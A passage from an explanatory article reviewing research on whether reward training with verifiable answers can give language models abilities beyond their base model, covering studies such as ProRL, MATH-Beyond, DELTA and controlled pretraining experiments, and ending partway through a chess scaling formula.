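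Better pretraining doesn't remove the problem. In their setting, ordinary supervised training on n examples reaches an average error of about 1/(γ²n). They prove that with fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) examples, any pretraining method can end up with a Q(ε) no better than blind guessing. Once there are enough examples to make Q(ε) useful, pretraining alone has brought the error down to about ε, which leaves little for outcome rewards to improve. They call this the base model barrier.

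The barrier applies to the worst case, in which a problem is either nearly mastered or out of reach. Real base models solve many problems only some of the time, and the first result allows large gains on these, such as R1-Zero's on AIME. The setting is also harder than mathematics usually is, because it assumes a single correct response, while many differently worded solutions to a math problem can earn the reward.

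Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu illustrated the theory with a small experiment on a toy model that wrote 128 tokens, choosing each from 32 options. Its problems fell into 32 clusters, and after supervised training its chance of success was below one in a trillion on four of them. The researchers then ran 4,000 steps of outcome-reward training, with 1,024 attempts per step. About 512,000 of those attempts would have gone to the four clusters, so at the starting rate the chance of even one success was less than one in a million. The success rate stayed at zero on all four but rose on clusters where it had started higher.

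They also compared Qwen3-8B-Base with the post-trained Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, with 64 attempts per problem. The post-trained model did better over most of the range, but both had a likelihood quantile of zero for the hardest problems. This fits the theory but doesn't strongly support it, because a problem that a model fails in all 64 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 4.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and reward training could make progress on such a problem.

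### Checking each step

The barrier disappears in this theory if the checker can judge partial responses. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu give the model a process reward after every token, which is 1 if the response is correct so far and 0 otherwise. During training, the model tries tokens at one position until the checker accepts one, then moves to the next position. In the worst case, the number of calls to the checker grows with N × k instead of k^N. For the toy model, that means 4,096 calls instead of about 10^193. In the experiment, process rewards raised the average success rate on the four clusters where outcome rewards had not improved it.

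In the earlier task of 20 steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, someone who gets feedback only after completing the whole task correctly will need about a million attempts. If a checker approves each step before the next one begins, each step takes two tries on average, or 40 for the whole task. The base model then only has to produce each next step at a measurable rate after a correct start, rather than the whole solution.

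The theory behind this solution assumes a checker that never makes a mistake, unlike the learned reward models that DeepSeek avoided. To approve every token, the checker must also know the correct response in advance or be able to recognise any correct beginning. How much the checker helps depends on how small a step it can judge. If a solution depends on an idea that takes 20 tokens to express, and the checker can judge the idea only when it is complete, the model has to find all 20 tokens before it gets any credit for them.

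Partial credit can be much rougher than this and still restart learning. In their film-dialogue task, Clay and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one based on edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's output into the target line. For mathematics, they used the AIME 2025 problem about pairs of integers described earlier and had a language model award credit for any of five components of the correct solution. Eight failed attempts can then score differently. If one finds a single component and the others find none, GRPO gives it the same advantage of +2.65 that a full success would have received, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward.

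Clay and colleagues report that a model can learn behavior to which its base model gave almost no probability, if the reward is dense and accurate enough. They conclude that the coverage limit applies to sparse rewards, not to reinforcement learning in general. That seems right, but in both tasks the reward contained much of the answer. Edit distance effectively reveals the line, and whoever chose the five components already knew the solution. These experiments show that reinforcement learning can teach a model unfamiliar behavior when someone can describe how to reach it. Such a reward may be hard to write for a problem that nobody has solved.

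### How the starting probability moves

The expected wait for a first success on a problem depends on the model's current success rate. That rate can rise before the model ever solves the problem, because all problems share the same parameters and learning to solve easier ones can make success on a hard one more likely. The 20-step task shows how large this effect can be. The table gives the average number of visits, with eight rollouts each, before a group contains a success.

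| Success rate per step | Visits before a first success |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 131,000 |
| 0.6 | 3,400 |
| 0.7 | 157 |
| 0.8 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 |

If training on shorter tasks of the same kind raises the model's success rate per step from 0.5 to 0.8, its success rate on the full 20-step task rises from about one in a million to about 1 percent. Developers can also start with easier versions of a problem or supply part of the solution. Given the first 15 steps, a model that still had a 0.5 success rate per step would complete the last five about 3 percent of the time, and more than one group of attempts in five would contain a success.

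The base model's success rate therefore does not limit what a long run can reach. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's lower bound covers learners that change as they train, but it describes a worst case in which progress on other problems doesn't help enough with the hard ones. Experiments are needed to find out how often real problems resemble that case.

The model's success rate on a hard problem can also fall during training before it produces a first correct answer. Wu and colleagues followed a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters through 300 steps of DAPO and tested it on 675 olympiad-style problems, with 256 attempts at each. After 30 steps, it solved 13 problems that the starting model had missed and missed 22 that the starting model had solved. After 300 steps, those counts were 5 and 61. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, some intermediate checkpoints solved more problems than the starting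 model, but the final one solved fewer on both.

### Problems that stay unlearned despite successes

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found that models often fail to improve even on problems they occasionally solve in training, so the wait for a first success is not the only obstacle. They trained three small models with GRPO on mathematics problems and tracked the hard ones, those with an initial success rate below 10 percent. They called a hard problem unlearnable if the model solved it at least once during training but still solved it less than 10 percent of the time after validation performance levelled off.

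They trained each model three times to reduce noise. The table gives percentages of the hard problems. The last two columns include only problems that fell into the same group in all three runs, so the rows don't add up to 100.

| Model | No success in at least one run | Unlearned despite successes | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.5 | 30.2 | 25.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 37.7 | 21.9 | 31.6 |
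| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.2 | 16.7 | 14.2 |

A lack of successful attempts was a common obstacle to learning, especially for Qwen2.5-3B, which trained on the largest and most varied set of problems. But each model also sometimes solved hard problems that it still did not learn, and these made up a substantial share of the hard problems.

Chen and colleagues tested whether those successes were just too few. They sampled four times as many rollouts as usual and built every group from exactly one correct answer and seven wrong ones, reusing an old correct answer when they had no new one. The model now improved more slowly on the learnable problems, but the gap between them and the unlearnable ones remained. Two stronger attempts to close it also failed. One used groups of 64 rollouts on the unlearnable problems alone, and the other used supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from another model.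 The failure of fine-tuning suggests that the difficulty isn't specific to learning from rewards.

GRPO's limits on each update didn't cause the failure to learn either. Under the starting model, correct answers to unlearnable problems were at least as probable as correct answers to other problems, and the limits cut off about the same share of updates for both. Loosening the limits or removing the KL penalty didn't help.

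Chen and colleagues found a better clue by comparing how different problems would change the model's parameters. Using Qwen2.5-0.5B, they took 100 problems from each group, sampled 1,000 answers to each problem, and computed the average gradient of the correct ones. The gradients for easy problems pointed in very similar directions. Those for unlearnable problems differed from one another and from those of every other group. Learning to solve other problems would therefore do little to help with the unlearnable ones, whereas the 20-step example relies on such help.

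Some of the successes may have been lucky guesses. When Chen and colleagues read the model's correct answers to unlearnable problems, they often found incoherent or mistaken reasoning. Rewarding such an answer reinforces a guess that is unlikely to work any better the next time.

"Unlearnable" is a strong word for these results. The threshold is arbitrary, and a problem whose success rate rose from 1 to 9 percent would still count as unlearnable. With longer training, the reward on some of these problems rose sharply while validation performance dropped, which looks more like memorising than learning. The models are also very small, and most of the detailed analysis comes from the smallest. A problem that is isolated for a model with half a billion parameters may be closely related to many others for a larger one.

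Chen and colleagues trace the difficulty to how the model represents these problems internally. Adding variants of the problems or gradually raising the difficulty during reward training did not make their gradients more like those of other problems, but extensive mid-training did.

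## Experiments in which reward training added new skills

Several groups report that reward training taught a model to solve problems it had failed in every attempt before the training. Some trained for much longer than usual. Others used tasks the model was very unlikely to have seen, or helped it with problems it could not solve alone. They used open models, mostly with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Many of these models had already been through distillation or other post-training, so the results often show what reward training adds after those stages, not after pretraining alone.

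### Thousands of steps

NVIDIA's ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, tests whether ordinary runs of a few hundred steps are too short for new abilities to appear. It started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model distilled from R1. The first version, from 2025, ran for 2,000 steps, and ProRL v2 ran for 3,000. Training covered five domains, and the tests included mathematics, code and Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles.

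NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes several measures to keep such a long run from stalling. Every 200 to 500 steps, the software replaces the reference model with the current one, so the penalty for drift does not keep tying the model to its starting point. Each update limits the probability ratio with bounds of 0.8 and 1.28, which leave more room for increases than decreases and let rare tokens become more likely faster. The software also discards groups in which all rollouts succeed or all fail. It applies a penalty for long answers intermittently, for example for 100 updates and then not for the next 500.

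NVIDIA reports that both pass@1 and pass@k kept rising over thousands of training steps. The project's boldest claim is that the trained model always solved some tasks that the starting model never solved, however often the researchers sampled it. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) identifies these tasks as Reasoning Gym puzzles about two-dimensional shapes made of letters.

Critics reply that ProRL might have drawn out abilities the starting model had already gained through distillation from R1. This is a good objection to the claim that reinforcement learning took the model beyond its pretraining, but a weaker one to the claim that it took the model beyond its starting point, because both models in the comparison had benefited from distillation. Running the same 3,000 steps from the undistilled Qwen model would show how much the result depends on R1.

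Saying that a model "never" solved a task also requires saying how many attempts it had, as Wu and colleagues' dice problems showed. ProRL discards groups of attempts that all fail, so a task the model truly never solved would have given it nothing to learn from. The first successes perhaps came from easier puzzles of the same kind or from skills the model picked up in other domains. That would still be expansion, but it would have built on things the model could already do.

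NVIDIA also reports that the trained model's answers share fewer short runs of words with pretraining text, and takes this as a sign of true innovation. This is weak evidence because answers to unusual puzzles will contain unusual runs of words whatever method the model uses.

### Problems that models fail 1,024 times

Independent tests of ProRL have been less favourable. Yang's test, described earlier, found at most a modest gain on problems the starting model had failed. *MATH-Beyond* tests this more directly because it contains only problems that open models fail.

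Its makers started with 53,682 competition problems and kept those with whole-number answers and no figures. They dropped every problem that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved within 16 attempts and took a sample of the rest. To exclude problems with wrong answer keys, they kept only those for which o4-mini-high or GPT-5-Mini, two closed OpenAI models, reached the listed answer within two attempts. They then removed any that appear in standard tests, which left 184. They gave 21 open models 1,024 attempts at each problem, which took more than 20,000 GPU hours. At least one model failed on each of 181 problems, and all 11 models they classed as base models failed on the same 41.

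The problems aren't especially hard for people. GPT-5 rated them by comparison with problems of known difficulty, and the median rating was 4 out of 10.

For each pair of models, the benchmark counts only the problems that the starting model missed in all 1,024 attempts. The trained model then gets 1,024 attempts at each of them. The table gives numbers of problems, converted from the published percentages. It includes both ProRL models, which are called Nemotron in the original.

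| Starting model | Trained model | Training | Missed before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL v1 | Reward | 115 | 9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL v2 | Reward | 115 | 11 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR | Reward | 115 | 6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Skywork-OR1 | Reward | 99 | 21 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 66 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 77 |

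So the extra training in ProRL v2 added two solved problems. Some of the gains in every row may also be luck. If the starting model has a 1 in 2,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail all 1,024 attempts about 60 percent of the time. Given a second set of 1,024 attempts, it would solve the problem about 40 percent of the time with no training. Sampling the starting models again would show how many of the 6 to 21 gains are due to luck.

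The reward-trained and distilled models started from different kinds of model, so the large gap between them is not a direct comparison of the two methods. All four reward-trained models started from a distilled model, after distillation had already added what it could, while the two distilled models started from pretrained ones. The table does show that small models can learn to solve many of these problems when given good solutions to copy. The reward-trained models therefore probably failed because they didn't find such solutions, as expected from the earlier argument about groups of failures.

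### A puzzle language the model had never seen

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark, DELTA, to test whether a model can learn to do something it could not do before. Its most unusual tasks come from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about factories that sort robots carrying strips of coloured tape. Sun and colleagues turned the game into a small programming language with its own syntax and wrote new puzzles for it, so neither the language nor the puzzles could have been in any model's pretraining data.

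A program in this language is a network of nodes. One kind of node removes the first colour on the tape and sends the robot down a route that depends on that colour. Another adds a colour to the end of the tape. In the HAS family of puzzles, the program must accept robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue, and reject all others.

The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model that had already been through general post-training. It failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles. At 95 percent confidence, 128 failures on one puzzle show only that the model's success rate on that puzzle is below 2.3 percent. But the puzzles closely resemble one another, and the 12,800 failures together put the average success rate below about 1 in 4,300.

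GRPO made no progress when only programs that passed every test earned a reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of tests passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs fully correct. Partial credit is limited here because a program that rejects every robot still passes all the tests in which the pattern is missing.

They took the model from this point and went back to rewarding only complete success. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1 percent of programs were correct. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the final model solved all 100 test puzzles. Sun and colleagues call this jump grokking, the term for sudden generalisation after a long period without visible progress. Each step used 768 rollouts, so even a success rate of 1 in 10,000 would have produced a correct program about every 13 steps. The partial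 credit therefore only had to get the model to succeed occasionally.

This result shows clear expansion at 128 attempts. It is more convincing than the experiments by Clay and colleagues in which the reward contained much of the answer, because a set of tests specifies what a program should do without showing how to write it. Programmers often have such tests before they have a solution.

It's harder to tell what the model learned. A program that looks for a pattern five colours long needs five stages to track how much of the pattern it has found. Each stage must send each of the four colours to the right place, which makes 20 routes. One wrong route can ruin the program, so, as in the earlier 20-step example, steady improvement on each route would hardly show in the overall success rate until near the end. Sun and colleagues interpret the jump as the moment when the model discovers the key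 strategy, but gradual improvement on the separate routes could produce a similar jump. Tracking progress through a pattern is also a standard exercise in computer science courses, so the model may have known the idea from pretraining and lacked only the ability to carry it out in an unfamiliar language.

Whether the method works also depends on the task. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, called PREPEND, the model earned slightly more partial credit but never solved a puzzle completely. Sun and colleagues also tried replacing partial credit with practice on other families. After the same basic puzzles, one copy of the model practised matching more complicated patterns, and another practised comparing binary numbers whose digits were represented by colours. Although the two sets of puzzles were about equally hard, only the first copy went on to master HAS, presumably because HAS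 also involves patterns. A 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model made the same jump on HAS, so it isn't peculiar to one small Qwen model.

In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the 4B model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. There were six kinds of scene, such as a rotating box or a moving box, with 1,000 training problems for each. The starting model sometimes solved the basic versions, so it didn't need partial credit. Its success rate jumped around step 200, after which it solved 70 to 85 percent of new problems at the basic level. On the next three levels of difficulty, it solved 50 to 75 percent, 15 to 50 percent and under 10 percent. It also solved 60 to 70 percent of problems that combined two kinds of scene, such as a moving box with gravity, compared with almost none before training. But it still failed nearly all problems with specially arranged periodic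 motion, which Sun and colleagues consider a test of qualitatively new solutions.

*OMEGA* (2025), an earlier benchmark that DELTA extends, reported a different result for mathematics. Reward training often raised accuracy on individual skills above 69 percent, but the models usually failed when a problem required two of them. Sun and colleagues suggest that coding skills are easier to combine because a program can include one module for the moving box and another for gravity. In a mathematics problem, the solver may have to work out how the two skills fit together.

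### Composing known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the most carefully controlled test of combining skills in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They first taught a language model a set of string functions with uninformative names, such as func_16. They showed it each function's definition, had it predict outputs, and fine-tuned it on its correct predictions. After that they hid the definitions, so the model had to remember what each function did.

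A problem's level is the number of functions it chains together. For example, the function func_16 removes adjacent repeats, so the level 1 answer for the string "tiheass" is "tiheas". If a second function reverses its input, the level 2 answer is "saehit". If a third writes its input twice, the level 3 answer is "saehitsaehit". The model receives only the function names and the starting string, and the reward depends only on the final string.

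When Yuan and colleagues trained the model on level 1 problems alone, it did not learn to chain functions. When they added level 2 problems, it improved sharply on those and on deeper chains it had never practised. As a control, they fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers to problems with chained functions. The training did not carry over to deeper chains, so successful examples alone weren't enough. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures and keeps sampling from the model as it changes.

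The level 1 result helps show whether a model fails because its individual steps are unreliable or because it can't combine them, which is hard to tell in ordinary mathematics. A model that gets each function right 90 percent of the time and knows how to chain them should solve about 73 percent of level 3 problems. The model trained on level 1 was good at single functions but still failed to combine them, so unreliable steps can't explain its failure. Training on level 2 must therefore have taught something about combining functions.

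*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* also offers an explanation for earlier findings on coverage. At level 1, and to a lesser extent at level 2, the starting model caught up with the trained one as the number of attempts grew, just as Yue and colleagues had found on standard tests. At level 3 and above, the trained model kept a large lead even with many attempts. Yuan and colleagues conclude that earlier studies mostly used problems the base model could already solve with enough attempts, which left little room to detect a new skill. That criticism fits MATH-500 well, but not the harder mathematics sets, where hundreds of problems were still unsolved and reward training led to solutions for almost none of them.

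Yuan and colleagues also found that the new skill transferred to the number puzzle Countdown. A model that had learned the basic skills for both tasks, but had practised combining them only on strings, did better at Countdown than models without that practice. So the model seems to have learned something general about working through a problem in stages. But pretraining surely included plenty of code with nested function calls. The training may have taught the model to apply a familiar procedure to functions it had just memorised, and an experiment with invented functions can't rule that out.

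Findings differ on how much preparation a model needs before reward training. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of arithmetic problems in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Reward training on chains of three to five problems worked well if earlier supervised fine-tuning had included some chains of two. Without those examples, reward training brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the problems separately. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The explanation may be that Yuan and colleagues included two-function problems in reward training, which their model could probably solve occasionally. The model in *Select and Improve* started reward training on chains of three or more, and if it never solved one, it received no reward to learn from.

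The order of training also seems to matter in the other direction. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills more than practice on separate skills improves the combinations. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model for their experiment and found that reward training enabled it to solve new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

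*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to real mathematics problems by joining them in pairs, so that the answer to the first becomes a number in the second. It then tested the models on chains of three problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent after reward training on single problems and after training that included the pairs.

| Model size | Single problems | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
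| 4B | 40.3 | 69.4 |
| 8B | 46.4 | 73.7 |
| 14B | 70.1 | 80.4 |
| 30B | 58.5 | 78.4 |

The gains are large, but models trained on single problems already solved 40 to 70 percent of the chains. By the definitions in this debate, the gains are therefore evidence of greater reliability rather than expansion.

### The shapes of Countdown solutions

A model that does well on longer problems may have learned only to keep going for longer, rather than to combine skills in new ways. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated these possibilities by looking at the structure of Countdown solutions, drawing each one as a tree in which every branch is a smaller calculation.

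With the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 9, for instance, (3 + 5) × (9 − 2) makes 56. Its tree is balanced because the last operation joins two calculations of equal size. The solution 3 + (5 × (9 − 2)) makes 38, and its tree is heavy on the right because the addition needs the result of the multiplication, which needs the result of the subtraction. Both use four numbers and three operations, so length can't explain any difference in success between them.

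After reward training, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practised and used tree shapes that had not appeared in training. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones. Right-heavy trees remained harder than other trees of the same depth, probably because the model writes from left to right. In the second example, it must commit to "3 +" before it has worked out whether the other numbers can make 35.

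This is good evidence that the models reused parts of solutions in new arrangements. It supports the claim about combining skills better than the claim about coverage, because the starting model might also have solved the new tree shapes if given thousands of attempts. The shapes were also new only to the reward training, since pretraining text contains arithmetic expressions of every shape.

### Teacher traces followed by reward

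A model that can't solve a problem by itself can be shown a successful solution. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) alternated between this kind of help and ordinary reward training. They aimed to turn problems on which every attempt in a group fails into problems the model can learn from through reward.

Cai and colleagues train each model in three rounds. Each round begins by giving the current model 256 attempts at every training problem, three times over. The number of attempts before the first correct answer determines the problem's difficulty. Software then selects about ten problems that took more than 32 attempts and about ten that the model never solved. A teacher model writes a solution to each, including a check halfway through and a look at an alternative approach. The researchers fine-tune the model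 on these solutions, then run GRPO on problems from a chosen range of difficulty. The default was 20 teacher solutions per round, but some rounds used as many as 43, and the total per model ranged from 60 to 103.

They tried this on five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. The table gives each model's average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, in percent.

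| Starting model | Before | Ordinary reward training | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

Ordinary training lowered scores slightly on average, but one model gained 14 points and another lost 15. Qwen3-8B scored only slightly higher overall with the curriculum than with ordinary training, and it scored lower on two of the three tests.

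Two of the tests are AIME contests with 30 problems each, so a single problem moves the score by 3.3 points, and random guessing would solve about 23 percent of the problems given 256 attempts at each. Scores on MATH-500 are steadier, and the average there rose from 86.6 percent to 92.1 percent with the curriculum but fell to 84.8 percent with ordinary training. The results on individual problems are clearest for the Llama model, which had failed all 256 attempts at 170 problems across the three tests. After the curriculum, it solved 90 of these and failed 21 that it had solved before.

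The starting scores are suspiciously low, however. On AIME 2025, three of the five starting models did worse in 256 attempts than random guessing would. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a thinking model, solved only 15 percent of MATH-500 in one attempt. Cai and colleagues measured 20.3 percent for Qwen3-8B on the same test, whereas Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, measured 80.2 percent for a model of that name. In Cai and colleagues' tests, many answers probably hit the token limit or came in a form that the checker rejected. Some of the expansion may therefore come from learning to finish answers and format them correctly, which Yang found to be a large part of other gains from reward training.

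Even if the gains are real, the experiment doesn't show whether they came from the reward or the imitated solutions, because the three setups it compares (the starting model, ordinary reward training and the full curriculum) differ in several ways at once. The imitated solutions could matter a lot despite their small number. They come from a stronger model, cover the problems the student most needs help with, and demonstrate habits of checking that apply to any problem. The earlier results on distillation also make imitation a plausible cause of wider coverage.

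Two more runs would help separate the effects of the teacher, the curriculum and the reward. One would fine-tune the model on the same teacher solutions without reinforcement learning. The other would keep the three rounds and the selection of problems but omit the teacher. If the solutions alone raised pass@256 by most of the 9.8 points, then imitation added the new abilities and the reward mainly made them reliable. If the curriculum worked nearly as well without a teacher, then the gain came mainly from the choice of problems. If both runs fell well short of the full method, that would support Cai and colleagues' explanation that the teacher makes a few successes possible and the reward builds on them.

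As a further control, researchers could test what the model learns from the teacher by replacing the teacher's solutions with equally long and careful solutions to easy problems, then running the same reinforcement learning. If coverage rose just as much, that would suggest the model had needed the teacher's style of working rather than its knowledge of hard problems. All of these runs would need the same amount of training and a token limit high enough for the starting models to finish their answers.

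### Training objectives that protect coverage

Other researchers change what the training rewards, without adding a teacher. Tan and colleagues first train the model only on its wrong answers, making them less probable and ignoring the right ones. Lowering the probability of a wrong answer leaves more for every other answer, whereas rewarding one correct answer also favours it over other correct answers. The update also leaves out the question, so it discourages the faulty reasoning in general, not just as a reply to one problem. They then train the model with ordinary GRPO.

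After 20 steps of the first phase, which learns only from failures, Qwen3-4B changed direction in its reasoning about 15 times as often and reflected on its work between six and seven times as often. Learning only from failures eventually made answers far too long, so the second phase is necessary. After both phases, Qwen3-4B averaged 57.5 percent accuracy over six mathematics tests, compared with 55.8 percent for GRPO alone. Qwen3-8B averaged 58.5 percent, compared with 57.0 percent for GRPO alone.

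Tan and colleagues also report higher pass@k than GRPO for up to 256 attempts, which shows that their method keeps more of the model's variety. Since GRPO often reduces coverage, a method can beat it without solving any problems the base model couldn't. Nguyen and colleagues' SELF did better, usually exceeding the base model's coverage as well.

Skywork-OR1, which solved 21 of the 99 problems its starting model had missed in *MATH-Beyond*, may be another case. Its developers controlled the model's entropy during training and sampled at a higher temperature, both of which encourage variety. But the model is also larger than the three that solved 11 or fewer, so the benchmark can't show which difference was responsible.

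## How pretraining sets what reward training can reach

The same reward training can help a lot or very little, depending on the model and the subject. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 31.2 points on MATH-500 but by only 5.2 on a pharmacology test. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 1.4 points on MATH-500 and 16.7 on the pharmacology test. Differences in pretraining data probably explain much of this, but nobody outside the companies that made these models knows what the data contained.

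An open corpus only partly solves the problem. Open models with saved checkpoints are often pretrained on trillions of tokens of internet text, which makes it hard to measure how much mathematics the data contains, as Bansal, Mohri and colleagues explain in a blog post (2026). They therefore pretrained their own model for the paper of the same title, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026).

Several groups now pretrain their own models so that they can control the whole corpus and repeat an experiment with one thing changed. The four studies below used models with 5 million to 4 billion parameters, far smaller than any frontier model. Some of these models were trained only on strings of letters or chess moves.

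### The edge of competence

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, built their corpus from arithmetic word problems. (This is a different group from the Zhang et al. who built RL-Replace.) Their software generates a network of interdependent quantities, then turns it into a story about zoo animals, schools or film festivals. The number of arithmetic operations in the network sets the difficulty.

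They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. An attempt counted as correct only if every required step and the final answer were right. All solutions followed a fixed format, so a program could check this. The results therefore don't depend on lucky guesses or on a language model's judgment.

Within 128 attempts (pass@128), the pretrained model solved nearly all problems with up to 10 operations, some with 11 to 14, and almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues call the middle group the model's edge of competence, meaning tasks that it tends to fail on one attempt but can solve within many.

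They then ran GRPO on about 200,000 samples from one of four ranges of difficulty. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, training on any of the four ranges improved accuracy but not pass@128. Training on 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20. Reward improved little when the model trained on the easiest or the hardest range. The hardest range went up to 20 operations, where the model almost never succeeded and so had almost nothing to learn from.

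This gain counts as expansion at 128 attempts under the coverage definition, but, as in the earlier 20-step example, it could come from the model doing familiar steps more reliably. Comparing single-step accuracy before and after training, on problems of equal length, would show how much of the gain came from better reliability.

The benefit of reward training also depended on how much difficult material the pretraining data contained. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of pretraining problems near the top of the 2-to-10-operation range and kept the reward training fixed. A larger share always produced a better final model, but reward training added less once pretraining covered these problems well. The largest gain from reward training on problems with 15 to 20 operations, more than 22 points of pass@128, came when problems near the top of the pretraining range made up 20 percent of the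 corpus.

Mid-training can provide some of the same preparation after pretraining. The model continues to predict text, but on narrower data, in this case mostly worked problems from the edge of its competence. When the researchers divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and reward training, a mixture beat reward training alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. On problems at the edge of competence, accuracy was highest when most of the compute went to mid-training and a little went to reward training. With larger budgets, however, reward training alone reached the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems, so mid-training may mainly have saved time.

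### Skills missing from the pretraining data

Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when the pretraining corpus contains little or nothing about a subject. Most of the corpus was zoo problems of every length up to 20 operations. School problems made up between 0 and 10 percent, and all of them were of the simplest kind, with two operations. Reward training then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems, at every length.

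The models failed to learn the longer school problems when school problems made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, but at 1 percent they learned even those with 20 operations. In another experiment, 0.1 percent was enough when the school problems in pretraining covered every length, and the improvement then carried over even if reward training used only zoo problems. One percent of this corpus is also 100 million tokens, which gives a model a lot of practice on two-step school problems.

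Ni and colleagues tested more kinds of unfamiliar task, using models of about 45 million parameters that transform short strings. One operation replaces each character according to a fixed mapping, and the other moves the first character to the end. For each test, they pretrained models on 67 million examples, fine-tuned them on 2,000 and ran GRPO on 1,000. They varied the share of pretraining examples that came from the unfamiliar task. The table gives GRPO's gains on that task, in percentage points of exactly correct answers.

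| Pretraining task | New task | Gain with no exposure | Largest gain | Exposure at largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 steps | 3 steps | 0 | 39 | 33.3% |
| 2 and 3 steps | 1 step | 6 | 36 | 33.3% |
| 5 and 6 characters | 7 characters | 0 | 21 | 12.5% |
| 6 and 7 characters | 5 characters | 0 | 0 | None |
| One set of symbols | A second set | 0 | 30 | 25% |
| Each operation alone | Move, then replace | 0 | 6 | 5% |
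| Each operation alone | Replace, then move | 0 | 10 | 2.5% |

Without exposure, GRPO helped only on the one-step task, which is part of every longer task in that model's pretraining. The gains on combined operations are small because the model could already solve most of these problems after pretraining. It got 75 percent of them right even when only 2.5 percent of the pretraining examples combined the two operations. The fourth row reflects a formatting problem, since the models wrote the wrong number of padding symbols and GRPO didn't correct this.

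Ni and colleagues conclude that GRPO sharpens the biases of pretraining and can't discover completely new solutions. They support this with a theorem based on the ideal reweighting that Wu and colleagues also used, in which the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of e^(1/β). The theorem is a poor explanation for the table. In that ideal, reward training adds most when the base model's success rate is

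1 / (1 + e^(1/(2β)))

which is about 4 in a million for a β of 0.04. A model with that success rate would probably never earn a reward in one pass through 1,000 examples, even with 64 rollouts for each. So the models most likely failed to improve because they never sampled a correct answer, which a longer run or an easier intermediate task might have changed. The study also measured single-attempt accuracy instead of pass@k, so a starting score of zero doesn't show that a model would fail in thousands of attempts.

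### Predicting the result from pretraining loss

If reward training depends this much on pretraining, we should be able to predict its results from the pretrained model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, because human games are plentiful and software can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in online games between people. They then fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations, as moves rather than words, before answering a puzzle. Finally, they trained the models with GRPO, using a reward of 1 only if the model played every move of the solution correctly.

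The researchers compared 36 combinations of pretraining and reward training, using models with 20 to 680 million parameters. On puzzles of intermediate difficulty, they fitted accuracy on one attempt with

accuracy = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C − 20)

L is the pretrained model's average loss on human games outside its training data. C is the compute spent on reward training, counted in arithmetic operations, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in that compute. At 10^20 operations the second term is zero, so accuracy is simply

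f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 L)

By this formula, a model with a loss of 0.55 would solve about 14 percent of the puzzles, and one with a loss of 0.50 about 24 percent. The gain g also depends on pretraining:

g = a + b log₁₀ T + c log₁₀ N

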